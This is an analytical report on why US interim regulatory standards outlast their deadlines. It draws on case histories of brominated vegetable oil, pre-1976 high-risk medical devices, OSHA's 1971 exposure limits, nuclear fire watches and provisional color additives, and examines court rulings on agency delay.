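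This failure rate counts a rule that is a week late the same as one that never appears. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, point out that both happen. They look at the problem from the agency's side, where it has to manage a list of rules within the limits of political feasibility and its own capacity. This resembles the explanation that agencies leave interim standards alone because other work comes first.

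Haeder and Yackee (*Handmaidens of the legislature*, 2022) found that agencies routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to issue rules that statutes assign to them. They also argue that agencies generally control the timing, and that choosing when to act is a political decision. If so, an overdue rule may reflect what the agency's leaders want as much as how many staff they have.

A deadline can still speed up a rule that finishes late. For example, a rule that would take five years without a deadline might take four with a three-year deadline. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, found that deadlines speed up agency action, but only modestly. The high failure rate therefore doesn't show that deadlines are useless, but a replacement date alone can't be relied on to get the final standard finished on time.

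Even the modest effect is difficult to interpret, because Congress chooses which rules get deadlines. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of public laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The study also predicts that deadlines work better in those periods, because politicians largely agree and want to secure their policies before they lose power. Some of the speed credited to deadlines may come from that agreement. Deadlines could also look less effective than they are if Congress sets them for rules that it already expects an agency to delay.

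Agencies meet deadlines set by courts much more often, hitting almost 80% of them according to the R Street Institute. Judges' power to enforce their orders is only part of the reason. A legislature usually has to guess how long the work will take before it starts, while a court often sets its date after the agency has missed an earlier one. By then much of the work may be done, and the agency can say how long the rest will take.

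Tight deadlines may also produce more interim rules. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines are associated with greater use of interim final rulemaking, which makes sense because skipping the proposal is one of the few ways to save months. For 84 of the 123 major rules that GAO examined for its 2012 report, agencies cited a statute that let them skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content or set a deadline too short for the normal process. Some such claims are weak. Asimow cites an earlier GAO study of rules from 1997, in which some agencies claimed urgency because of deadlines that had long passed.

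If a law requires only "a rule" by a certain date, an agency can comply by issuing an interim rule and leave the fuller version for later. In the battery example, a regulator could meet the 2033 date by issuing a second interim standard with a limit of 75 °C. A study of deadlines might count that as a success, even though the 60 °C limit, the independent tests and the coverage of small packs would still be missing.

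## Case histories of interim standards that lasted for decades

Four US cases give some detail on what the responsible officials were doing while provisional rules remained unfinished, and on whether anyone was hurt. Counts of unfinished rules don't include this information. The cases concern an additive in soft drinks, high-risk medical devices, limits on chemicals in workplace air, and fire protection at nuclear plants. Only the additive's rule was called "interim" and had an end date from the start. In the other three cases, Congress or a regulator temporarily accepted a weaker safeguard and left the end date open.

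### Brominated vegetable oil in soft drinks

Brominated vegetable oil (BVO) is vegetable oil with bromine atoms bonded to it. The bromine weighs down citrus flavoring so that it doesn't float to the top of a drink. Manufacturers had used BVO since the 1920s, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed it as "generally recognized as safe", so they needed no specific permission. A Canadian study in 1969 found heart damage in rats given high doses, and FDA took BVO off the list in January 1970. Drinks contained about 150 parts per million (ppm) of BVO at the time, according to FDA's *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024).

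A trade association of flavor makers asked for permission to use a tenth of that amount. FDA saw no immediate threat to health at 15 ppm but wanted longer studies to support the limit. In July 1970 it allowed BVO in fruit-flavored drinks at up to 15 ppm for three years while those studies went ahead. The interim standard therefore removed most of the exposure immediately, but it lacked the proof of safety behind an ordinary approval.

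eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online text of its food and drug rules, sets out FDA's general conditions for interim additives, in force since 1977. Within 60 days, somebody must satisfy FDA that suitable studies have begun. Progress reports are due every January and July. If the studies lapse, FDA must publish an order immediately revoking the permission. When the studies are complete, the Commissioner must promptly review the data, end the interim rule, and either issue a regular approval or remove the substance from the food supply. The BVO rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also called for reports every six months and prompt final results.

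The three years ran out in 1973. In October 1974 FDA made the permission indefinite to allow time for further studies. By then the trade association had submitted several sets of results. According to an FDA spokeswoman quoted in BeverageDaily's *FDA* (2013), it submitted them between 1971 and 1974, and FDA finished reviewing them in 1981. Scientific American's *Brominated Battle* describes two of the industry's studies. In one, pigs ate BVO for two years, and FDA concluded that 1,200 ppm had no effect. In the other, beagles ate up to 3,600 ppm for two years without heart damage. FDA had doubts about the beagle study's quality control and accepted it only after an independent audit.

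By its own account, FDA had the evidence for a final decision in 1981, but it did not propose one for another 42 years. In 2013 an FDA spokeswoman said that the studies supported the 15 ppm limit with about a 100-fold margin of safety, and that removing the interim status was "not a priority". FDA faced no penalty for the delay, whereas a company that abandoned its studies risked losing its permission.

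FDA later gave a different reason in *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2023), the proposal that preceded the final rule. It wrote that it had lacked enough data either to make the permission permanent or to revoke it. This seems inconsistent with the 2013 statement, because if the studies showed BVO to be safe, FDA could have issued a permanent approval. The 2023 explanation probably reflects a 2014 FDA review, in which the agency judged the old studies much less favorably, rather than its reasons for inaction in the decades before.

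The 2014 reviewers still saw no evidence of a health threat at the permitted level. But they found that many of the old studies had poor designs by modern standards, ambiguous results or badly chosen doses, and did not clearly establish a safe level for long-term use. They listed four open questions: whether BVO harmed the thyroid, built up in the body, harmed the developing brain or impaired reproduction. FDA and its research partners studied the thyroid and build-up first, because bad results there would make the more complex studies unnecessary.

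In *Toxicological evaluation of brominated vegetable oil in Sprague Dawley rats* (2022), Woodling, Chitranshi and colleagues fed six-week-old rats a diet containing 0, 0.002%, 0.02%, 0.1% or 0.5% BVO for 90 days. Enlarged thyroid cells were significantly more common in males at the two highest doses and in females at the highest. At the highest dose, both sexes also had higher levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone, and males had lower levels of one of the hormones the thyroid produces. Brominated fats collected in the heart, liver and body fat in proportion to the dose.

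FDA's final rule goes further and reports enlarged thyroid cells in males at every dose. Both accounts can be correct, since a few affected animals in a low-dose group may not be enough for statistical significance. But the difference affects the margin of safety. FDA estimated that Americans consumed an average of 0.08 milligrams of BVO per kilogram of body weight a day, and heavy consumers (the 90th percentile) 0.15. If a rat eats 5–10% of its body weight in food each day, the 0.02% diet supplies 10 to 20 milligrams per kilogram, roughly 70 to 130 times a heavy consumer's intake. FDA typically wants an additive to be safe in animals at 100 times human exposure or more. BVO is close to that threshold if only the statistically significant thyroid results count. If the changes at the lowest dose also count, it clearly fails, because that dose was only about 7 to 13 times a heavy consumer's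 intake.

The build-up of bromine strengthens FDA's case. Bromine levels in the rats were still rising after 90 days, and FDA estimated that brominated fats could persist for up to 587 days after BVO left the diet, so a 90-day study may understate the effect of drinking BVO for years. The legal test is a reasonable certainty of no harm, so FDA did not have to prove that BVO injures people. By 2023, FDA no longer had that certainty.

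FDA's final rule prohibiting brominated vegetable oil (BVO) in food took effect in August 2024 and gave companies another year to comply. All of the more than 40 comments FDA received on the proposal supported it. California passed a law in October 2023 banning BVO from 2027, but that law did not start the federal process. National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Rule to Prohibit Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2023) points out that the revocation was already on FDA's agenda in spring 2023.

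Evidence that the long delay hurt anyone is thin. Scientific American recounts two medical reports. In 1997, doctors in California described a man who drank two to four liters of orange soda a day and developed headaches, memory loss and poor muscle coordination. A 2003 report from Ohio described a man who drank eight liters a day for several months and developed ulcers on his hands, then recovered after he quit. At the full 15 ppm, eight liters contain about 120 milligrams of BVO, about 13 times FDA's figure for a heavy consumer. These cases show that the permitted concentration could poison someone who drank extreme amounts, but they don't show how it affected ordinary drinkers. The economic summary that accompanies FDA's *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* doesn't estimate the monetary value of the health benefits because the clinical data are too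 limited.

The ban was cheap by the time it came. When FDA proposed it, the agency calculated that it would pay for itself if it prevented $150,000 worth of illness a year. That figure is so low partly because many manufacturers had already reformulated their drinks. PepsiCo announced in 2013 that it would remove BVO from Gatorade, after an online petition drew more than 200,000 signatures, though the company denied any connection. An earlier ban would have cost more but prevented more exposure, and drinks makers in Europe and Japan had managed without BVO for decades.

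Of the five explanations for why interim standards last, the default and the agency's other priorities fit this case best. Missing evidence explains the delay after 2014, when FDA had to organise the studies itself, but hardly explains the delay from 1981 to 2013, when FDA considered the evidence good enough. Industry resistance also explains little. The interim status was useful to soft-drink companies, which cited FDA's permission as proof that BVO was safe, but none defended it when FDA proposed to end it. The explanation that the interim standard was adequate seemed plausible until 2014, although FDA never tested it by proposing a permanent approval. Counsel Stack's *Part 180 — Food Additives Permitted in Food or in Contact with Food* shows that acrylonitrile copolymers, mannitol and saccharin are still on the interim list.

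### High-risk medical devices from before 1976

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided medical devices into three classes. Class III, the highest-risk class, includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. Makers of these devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, typically including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective. Most lower-risk devices that need review go through a lighter process called 510(k), after a section of the food and drug law. The maker only has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

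Congress made an exception for types of class III device that were on the market before 28 May 1976. Makers could use the 510(k) route, which required less proof than full approval, for these types and for new devices substantially equivalent to them. FDA had to act on each type separately, so this interim standard stayed in force for a type until FDA issued a regulation that either required full approval for it or moved it to a lower class.

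After 14 years, Congress added deadlines in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which gave FDA until 1 December 1995 to decide whether each remaining type belonged in class III. If FDA kept a type there, it had 12 months to set a schedule for requiring full approval. The Act set no deadline for the final standard itself. It also had no hammer provision to end the 510(k) route automatically for any type still undecided in December 1995.

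FDA missed the 1995 date for many types of device. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions under the lighter 510(k) route and cleared 228 of them, covering 24 types of device. These submissions were more likely than the lower-class ones to be for devices that were implanted, sustained life or posed a significant risk to patients. By October 2008 FDA had moved four of the 24 types to class II, and the other 20 could still use the 510(k) route. When GAO asked when they would finish, FDA officials said the agency was committed to the task but gave no time frame.

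Over the same five years, FDA granted 170 original premarket approvals. Excluding supplements to earlier approvals, 57% of the 398 successful class III submissions therefore took the route that Congress had meant to close. A company may file a 510(k) for a modest change to its own product, so this figure can't be read as the share of new high-risk products that avoided full review. The success rate was 67% under 510(k) and 78% for original approvals, but this doesn't show that 510(k) was the harder test, because companies that undertake clinical studies for an approval have probably dropped their weakest candidates before they apply.

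The 510(k) route also lets devices gradually drift away from those of 1976, because a newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next one. GAO found that all the class II and III devices cleared in 2005–2007 had the same intended use as a device already on sale, but about 14% had new technological characteristics. If every generation of a device had a 14% chance of introducing something new, only about one line of devices in five would go through ten generations with no new technology. As changes accumulate, doctors' experience with the original device becomes less relevant to the newer ones.

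Some metal-on-metal artificial hips came to market this way. Their ball and socket are both metal, and as they rub together they can shed particles that damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold one such total hip replacement, the ASR XL, in the United States under a 510(k) clearance. In August 2010 it recalled its ASR hips, of which surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In the British joint registry, about 13% of patients with the total hip had needed another operation within five years. The benchmark in British guidance at the time was no more than 10% over ten years.

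DePuy also made a version for hip resurfacing, an operation that caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its top. That version needed full approval in the United States, which FDA declined to give in 2009, and it never went on sale there. The different outcomes are unusually good evidence that the missing final standard mattered, because the two products came from the same company and had much in common. The evidence is not conclusive, because by 2009 FDA could see reports of failures from other countries, and it might have been less strict with an application made when the total hip was new.

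FDA closed the 510(k) route for metal-on-metal total hips in February 2016, 40 years after the original law and 20 after the 1995 date. Manufacturers that wanted to keep selling them had 90 days to apply for approval, and no hip of this type has approval today. FDA began working through the list more systematically in April 2009, three months after GAO's report. Some of its last decisions covered electroconvulsive therapy machines, in 2018, and devices that pass a weak current through the head to treat anxiety or insomnia, in 2019.

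The agency's limited resources and the continuation default explain much of this delay. FDA had to write a separate regulation for every type, each with its own evidence and objectors, while also handling thousands of new submissions a year, including 13,199 for lower-risk devices alone over the five years GAO studied. Manufacturers' interests probably mattered too, since anyone selling under a 510(k) clearance would have had to pay for clinical studies, but GAO's findings do not show how hard they resisted. FDA evidently judged the lighter review adequate for some types, because it moved them to class II when it got to them. But while the list stayed open, doctors and patients could not tell those types from ones like the metal hips.

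### Workplace exposure limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Secretary of Labor two years to adopt existing federal standards and industry consensus standards as binding rules, without the usual public comment. In May 1971, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used this power to adopt, among other standards, limits on the concentration of roughly 400 chemicals in workplace air. Most of these limits came from a list published in 1968 by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional body.

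Whether these were interim standards is debatable. The Act does not call them interim or set a date for replacing them. The Senate committee responsible for the bill conceded that the existing standards might be less effective and less up to date than it would like, but it wanted a national minimum quickly and expected constant improvement afterwards. Congress did set a deadline elsewhere in the Act, where OSHA may issue an emergency standard against a grave danger but must issue a permanent one within six months. The 1971 limits had no such deadline.

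In January 1989 OSHA tried to replace its 1971 exposure limits with a single rule that lowered the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 others that had none. Labor unions challenged some of the new limits as too weak, and industry groups challenged others as too strict. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance individually, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit. In 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits.

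OSHA has been slowly updating its interim standards one at a time. Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule* cites a 2012 GAO finding that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, considered that figure conservative for major standards. OSHA's own flowchart shows a process of seven stages and 48 potential steps that takes about 13 years. For many rules, OSHA has to show a significant risk, which it generally takes to mean one death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. It must also show that the rule is technically and economically feasible for whole industries.

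In 2014 OSHA said that 95% of its exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. It had updated or added limits for about 30 chemicals in 43 years. At that pace, revising the remaining 450 or so would take more than six centuries, though some may not need revision. OSHA has since issued new standards for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017, but these barely change the total.

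The silica standard gives the best indication of how much harm delay can do. OSHA estimated that it would save more than 600 lives and prevent more than 900 new cases of silicosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, each year. If that is right, every year under the old limit eventually led to hundreds of avoidable deaths. The estimate is a prediction that depends on how well employers comply, and because silica disease can take decades to develop, the benefits arrive long after the change. Silica is also one of the most widespread hazards on OSHA's list. The remaining limits include chemicals to which few people are exposed, so the silica figures can't be multiplied by 450 to estimate the total harm.

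This case fits the high cost of replacement better than any of the other explanations. OSHA did replace its old limits, so it had neither forgotten them nor decided that they were good enough. After it lost in court, replacing them became far more expensive because it had to repeat the analysis for each chemical. More staff would have helped, but so would a law that let OSHA copy newer consensus standards, as it had copied the old ones in 1971 under a two-year power that had long expired. Congress had made it easy to adopt the interim standard but left its replacement to the ordinary procedure, which later requirements made steadily harder.

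A final standard is slow to arrive and also fairly hard to remove, partly because employers invest in complying with it. As reported in Safety+Health, Denise Grab and Bethany Davis Noll of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity explain that an agency needs a more detailed justification for repealing a rule if companies have already spent money on compliance. Barab thought that a repeal takes almost as long as a new standard.

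### Fire watches at nuclear plants

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks around cables and set fire to the insulating foam. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including many that controlled safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with detailed fire-protection rules, which are mainly meant to prevent a single fire from destroying both of the duplicate systems that can shut a reactor down safely. Where cables for both systems run through the same area, an operator can enclose one set in a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Alternatively, it can use a one-hour barrier with detectors and automatic sprinklers, or keep the two sets 20 feet apart with nothing flammable between them.

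When a required fire barrier is missing or defective, the operator may keep the reactor running if it takes a compensatory measure, a temporary protection used until the barrier is repaired. The most familiar is a fire watch, in which a worker patrols the area, often hourly, or stays there continuously. The worker can spot smoke and raise the alarm, but cannot hold back flames for an hour while the reactor shuts down. An hourly patrol can also miss a fire that starts just after the worker leaves.

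In 1992 the NRC warned operators that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material in use at many US plants, had failed fire tests well before its rated time. Operators set up fire watches while they worked out what to do. The repairs were expensive, the NRC and the industry argued over how to test the material, and at some plants the fire watches went on for years. In 1998 the NRC was still issuing orders binding individual operators to completion dates. In 2005 another barrier material, Hemyc, failed NRC tests, and more plants needed stopgaps.

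In 2008, GAO reviewed the NRC's oversight of fire protection and found that some operators had relied on compensatory measures for extended periods, in some cases years, instead of making repairs. The NRC had never defined how long "interim" could last, and it had no central database showing which measures were in place at which reactors or for how long. GAO recommended that the NRC create a database, set a time limit, and assess the safety significance of any measure that had exceeded the limit. The NRC replied that the report was accurate and complete and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, but it did not commit to a time limit in that reply.

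In 2004 the NRC began letting operators comply through an analysis of the fire risks at their own plant instead of the prescriptive rules of 1980. Operators that chose this option could keep many existing shortfalls, with compensatory measures in place, while they prepared the analysis and the NRC reviewed it. Shearon Harris in North Carolina was the first plant to complete the change and received its approval in 2010. The final standard for some missing barriers therefore changed while the stopgap was still in place, and the operator could end the fire watch by showing that the barrier was unnecessary.

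No one has documented an injury to the public from these measures. GAO counted 125 fires at US nuclear sites from 1995 to 2007, and the NRC rated the safety significance of all of them as limited. That is some reassurance about ordinary fires, but not much about rare severe ones. About 100 reactors operated over those 13 years, for a total of roughly 1,300 reactor-years. Even if none of them had a severe fire, the true rate could still be as high as one per 430 reactor-years (the 95% upper bound), or about one every four years across 100 reactors. The real rate is very probably much lower, but engineers have to show that by analyzing the plants, because the accident record is too short.

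The default again explains much of the delay. A fire watch had no expiry date, and until 2008 the NRC did not keep a national list that could show which ones were overdue. Yet operators had some reason to finish the repairs, since they had to pay for patrols as long as a barrier was defective. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of procrastination, a steady cost of this kind should bring the repair forward. It often did not, which suggests that the repairs cost far more than the patrols. Waiting was also sensible because operators did not know which barriers would pass a test or, later, which rules would apply. An operator that rebuilt its barriers early might have had to rebuild them again, or might have found that the work was unnecessary. Whether a fire watch was adequate depended on the room, and the GAO complained that the NRC had no systematic way to tell.

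### Cases chosen because they lasted

All four standards were included because they persisted, so they can't be used to estimate how common such persistence is. A feature they share may also be common in regulation generally, rather than a cause of persistence. All four had a continuation default, for example, but so do most rules. Suppose that 100 interim standards have such a default, and that agencies replace 90 of them on time. Someone who studied only the other ten would find a continuation default every time and might conclude that it delayed replacement, even though the 90 replaced on time had it too.

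Comparisons within a case can reveal more about causes than another example of a long-lived standard, because the agency and the law stay the same. For example, FDA moved four of GAO's 24 device types to a lower class by 2008 and left 20 open. A study could examine what distinguished the four, such as simpler evidence or fewer objectors. The two DePuy hips allow a similar comparison for harm. For delay, the best test would compare these four cases with interim standards that were as hard to replace but that agencies replaced on schedule, though such standards rarely attract a GAO report or a petition with 200,000 signatures.

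The same selection affects the evidence of harm. The metal hips became a scandal, so registries, courts and journalists examined them closely. Nobody has looked as hard at most of the other devices that came through the 510(k) route, or at most of the chemicals on the 1971 list. Some of those standards may have done no harm, while others may have allowed exposures that caused diseases no doctor traced back to them. The cases are also all American, and three of the four agencies had to deal with hundreds of separate products, substances or rooms, so they could finish much of the work and still leave some items unresolved for years. An interim standard that needs only one replacement decision could turn out quite differently, although the single decision needed for BVO took 54 years.

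## Court rulings on repeated extensions and missed dates

Consumer advocates sued FDA three times between 1977 and 1985 to stop it from extending its interim approval of dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics. The courts upheld the extensions each time, and the last individual dye stayed on the interim list until 1990, 27 years after the original replacement date. Unlike the permission for brominated vegetable oil, which FDA had made indefinite, the approval of the dyes would lapse unless FDA extended it, and each extension gave opponents a decision to challenge in court.

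### The provisional list of color additives

Before 1960, manufacturers could sell a dye unless FDA tested it and found it unsafe. The U.S. *Color Additive Amendments of 1960* reversed the burden of proof by treating a color as unsafe until FDA had data establishing its safety and listed it permanently. Colors already in use went onto a provisional list while their makers tested them. Each provisional listing expired on a "closing date", at first 12 January 1963, two and a half years after the law passed. FDA could postpone the date for a particular color, or end a listing "forthwith" if it judged this necessary to protect public health.

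| Date | Colors on the provisional list | What FDA did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | More than 190 | Postponed the first closing date in January 1963 |
| September 1976 | 84 | Found the older long-term studies inadequate |
| February 1977 | 52 | Gave 31 colors until January 1981 for new studies |
| March 1981 | 23 | Postponed all 23 dates by one to three and a half years |
| September 1985 | 10 | Postponed nine dates again; the tenth color awaited a hearing |
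| 1987 | 3 | Kept postponing dates for Red Nos. 3, 33 and 36 |
| February 1990 | None | Ended the provisional listing of Red No. 3 |

Most of these counts come from Judge Stanley Harris's opinion in *Public Citizen v. Dept. of Health & Human Services* (1986), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A judge in an earlier case gave 84 as the number for 1960, which would make FDA's early progress look much worse. The earlier judge probably misdated the figure, since Harris gives 84 for 1976 and both judges give 52 for 1977. The list also never fully emptied. A later edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still includes "lakes", pigments made by fixing a dye to a solid base, with the closing date left blank.

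FDA blamed the delay up to 1977 on the length of the studies, a legal dispute over cosmetic ingredients, and changing scientific standards. In 1971 it asked for tests of birth defects and reproduction. In 1976 it decided that the 1960s feeding studies were too weak. Most had used 25 animals per group, and FDA now recommended at least 50 (FDA, *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3*, 1990). FDA said the 1977 extension should "close the books" and that it would allow more time only in "extraordinary circumstances". Four years later it found such circumstances for 23 colors, citing a shortage of laboratories and its own decision to raise the doses partway through the tests.

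Rising standards can prolong an interim approval indefinitely. Under the 1981 schedule, the last reports were due in September 1983, more than six years after FDA ordered the studies. FDA had raised its requirements in 1971 and 1976. If it had continued at that pace, every round of tests would have been out of date before it ended. FDA could have avoided this by judging each color on the tests it had approved at the start, but that would have meant accepting weaker evidence.

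Because the listings expired by default, companies that wanted to keep selling a color had to pay for the studies, and the studies were done. FDA also enforced the conditions. FDA's *Provisional Listing of D&C Blue No. 6; Termination of Closing Date* (1977) ended approval of a drug and cosmetic dye for failure to comply with them. In June 1986, Citeline, a trade news service, reported that FDA had ended Red No. 37's listing with immediate effect after the industry withdrew its petition. This supports the prediction that interim standards end sooner when the law requires a specific party to supply the evidence and withdraws permission if the evidence doesn't arrive. The effect was much weaker than the original date implied, because FDA could keep moving the date.

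### The two opinions in McIlwain v. Hayes

Two consumers and two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, challenged the 1981 extensions. They argued that FDA's power to grant extensions was no longer valid after more than 20 years. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for FDA by two votes to one in *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1982).

Judge Robert Bork, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had set no maximum number of extensions or total time, and that the phrases "from time to time" and "period or periods" showed that it expected several extensions for a single color. He wrote that Congress had limited FDA's discretion in "several respects only", which FDA and later judges counted as two. An extension had to be consistent with public health, and FDA had to judge that the scientific work was going forward in good faith and would finish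 as soon as reasonably practicable. Bork thought FDA met both conditions. No test had yet shown a problem with any of the 23 colors, and many or all of them would have passed if testing methods had not changed.

Judge Abner Mikva based his dissent on Congress's reasons for acting. FDA had told Congress that it might need "as much as 20 years" to test the existing colors itself, so Congress shifted the burden to industry. Congress also refused the industry's request to exempt colors already on sale. The responsible cabinet secretary testified that a two-year feeding test would settle the vast majority of cases, and that public health required keeping any doubtful color out of use until it was shown to be safe. Mikva wrote that, after 22 years of extensions, the court was giving industry the victory that Congress had denied it.

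The Act's text supports Bork on the number of extensions, and Mikva conceded that Congress had not explicitly limited the number. Bork is less convincing on their total length. Congress allowed the old colors "on an interim basis for a reasonable period" and "pending the completion of the scientific investigations". Bork wrote that the reasonable period "is defined as" the time needed to complete the investigations. The Act contains no such definition, and if the two phrases mean the same thing, the first adds almost nothing.

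Mikva's reading has a different weakness. He took a reasonable period to be generally no longer than two and a half years. But Congress made that the first closing date, gave FDA power to extend it, and did not say that extensions should be rare. His evidence that they should be rare comes from testimony and speeches.

A reading between the two seems to fit the text best. FDA could extend a date as often as it liked, but it had to show that the total time was still reasonable for that color, considering the possible harm and how much anyone would lose without it. On that reading, FDA might still have won in 1982 for colors with clean test results, but it would have had more difficulty later.

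### Extensions after tests had found tumors

By the time Public Citizen sued again in January 1985, six of the remaining colors had caused tumors in laboratory animals at high doses. In December 1983 an expert panel had found convincing evidence that one of them, Red No. 3, caused cancer in rats. FDA postponed the dye's closing date 11 times between October 1983 and June 1985, usually by about two months. Manufacturers argued that the dye caused the tumors by disturbing the rats' thyroid hormones, and that this would not happen at the doses people consume. FDA wanted to examine that argument before deciding.

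Public Citizen asked the court to end the sale of nine colors within 30 days unless FDA found them safe. It made three arguments:

- The law required a prompt decision once industry had submitted its data.
- The Delaney Clause, which bars FDA from permanently listing any color found to cause cancer in people or animals, should apply to provisional colors too.
- FDA had delayed unreasonably. The nine colors had been on the list for 24 years, and most had been awaiting a decision for more than 29 months, although the statute envisaged about six.

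Judge Harris rejected all three. Following *McIlwain*, he found that the extensions met both of Bork's conditions, partly because the industry estimated the human cancer risk from four of the dyes at no more than one in a million. He held that the Delaney Clause covered permanent listings only. He added that FDA's delay could not be unreasonable as long as the agency satisfied the conditions for extending.

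In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit affirmed the lower court's result. FDA had dealt with most of the colors by then, and only three were still at issue. The court wrote that "McIlwain controls", though it admitted that the earlier case had concerned waiting for new tests, whereas FDA was now reviewing finished ones. It declined to decide whether the Delaney Clause barred Red No. 3 because FDA had not yet decided what had caused the tumors, so FDA's delay also postponed a ruling on whether the dye was legal.

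In the same opinion, the court struck down FDA's permanent listing of two colors that had recently left the provisional list, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The judges accepted that these risks were trivial but found that the Delaney Clause made no exception for them. In July 1988 the agency denied the industry's petition to list Red No. 19 (*Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of D&C Red No. 19*, 1988).

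Together, these rulings meant that FDA could lawfully keep a dye with a tiny cancer risk on sale while it was still studying the dye, but not once it had reached a conclusion. There is little sign that FDA deliberately exploited this, because it had tried to list both dyes permanently in 1986. Still, when the legal test for interim approval is weaker than the test for final approval, an agency and the companies it regulates can have a reason to put off a final decision.

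### Red No. 2 and the ease of withdrawal

Provisional status also made a color easier to remove, as FDA showed with Red No. 2, a dye that manufacturers had used widely for nearly 70 years. FDA had postponed the dye's closing date 15 times, most recently on 5 January 1976. Two weeks later, it announced that it would end the dye's provisional approval.

The evidence came from a badly run study. Staff had not kept the doses of different groups of rats separate, and many tissues had decayed. A statistician found malignant tumors in 14 of 44 female rats in the high-dose group and 4 of 44 in the low-dose group. Males showed no significant increase, and no single type of tumor had become more common. A working group concluded that the study suggested a cancer risk and "could never be used as a demonstration of safety".

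In *Certified Color Manufacturers Association v. Mathews* (1976), manufacturers argued that FDA had to prove Red No. 2 was hazardous before ending its approval. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the industry had the burden of proof and that the law allowed FDA to act on a perceived risk. The court also excused FDA from asking for public comments first, because Congress had authorised it to act "forthwith" and "at any time". The judges added that they might not have made the same decision themselves. Their deference helped FDA remove Red No. 2, and similar deference helped it keep 23 other colors on sale six years later.

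In 1969, FDA permanently listed Red No. 3 for food and swallowed drugs, while its use in cosmetics and external drugs stayed provisional. FDA ended the provisional uses in February 1990, citing cancer in rats. According to CSPI's *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*, FDA said that it would "take steps" to ban the dye from food as well. FDA issued that ban 35 years later, in *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), after CSPI and others had petitioned for it.

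People therefore went on eating a dye that FDA no longer allowed in face powder. The agency, the chemical and the main evidence were the same, so the difference in legal status is a likely cause of the different treatment. Ending a permanent listing was slower because, if anyone affected asked for an advisory committee on the cancer question, FDA normally had to wait for its report. The closing date for the provisional uses may also have mattered, since its arrival in 1990 meant FDA had to extend or end them, while the food listing had no such date.

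### How courts judge agency delay in general

Most overdue rules have no extension power like the one for colors, so challengers rely on an agency's general duty to act within a reasonable time. Federal courts usually assess such claims with six factors that the D.C. Circuit set out in Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC (1984), known as TRAC:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
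2. If Congress gave a timetable or otherwise indicated how fast it expected the agency to act, that helps define what is reasonable.
3. Delays that might be acceptable in economic regulation are less acceptable when human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider how speeding up one task would affect the agency's other, possibly more important, work.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms and how badly.
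6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency had no improper motive.

For safety standards, the third and fourth factors often conflict. A late standard may endanger people, but so may delaying the agency's other work to finish it. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the FDA to decide on a company's generic drugs, even though the agency had missed a 180-day statutory deadline. The court reasoned that an order would only move that company ahead of others in the queue.

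A statutory deadline helps most when the agency has no power to extend it. In 1962 Congress gave makers of older drugs two years to show that their products worked. FDA let some of these drugs stay on sale longer while companies gathered evidence, and in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held this unlawful. FDA lost a similar case in 1979. Bork cited both cases in *McIlwain* and pointed out that Congress had given FDA the power to extend deadlines for colors but not for drugs. The drug cases and *McIlwain* involved the same agency, the same trial court and similar gaps in evidence, so the wording of the statutes probably explains most of the difference in outcome.

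Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline it cannot extend. The Tenth Circuit has held that a judge must order the agency to act. The D.C. Circuit gives a missed deadline considerable weight but may still refuse to order action, as it did in the generic drug case.

When a court intervenes, it can set a date, require progress reports and keep the case open until the agency finishes, but it generally cannot dictate what the agency decides. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Brock* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found OSHA on the verge of unreasonable delay over a short-term limit for ethylene oxide in workplace air. The court ruled out any delay beyond OSHA's proposed schedule, but OSHA could comply either by issuing the limit or by explaining publicly why workers didn't need one.

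Even a statutory deadline for replacing an interim standard may not oblige an agency to adopt a permanent one. The law gave OSHA six months to replace its emergency Covid-19 standard for healthcare with a permanent standard. In 2022, nurses' unions asked the D.C. Circuit to order OSHA to do so. The court refused, holding that OSHA had discretion over whether to adopt a permanent standard at all. OSHA abandoned work on the permanent standard in January 2025.

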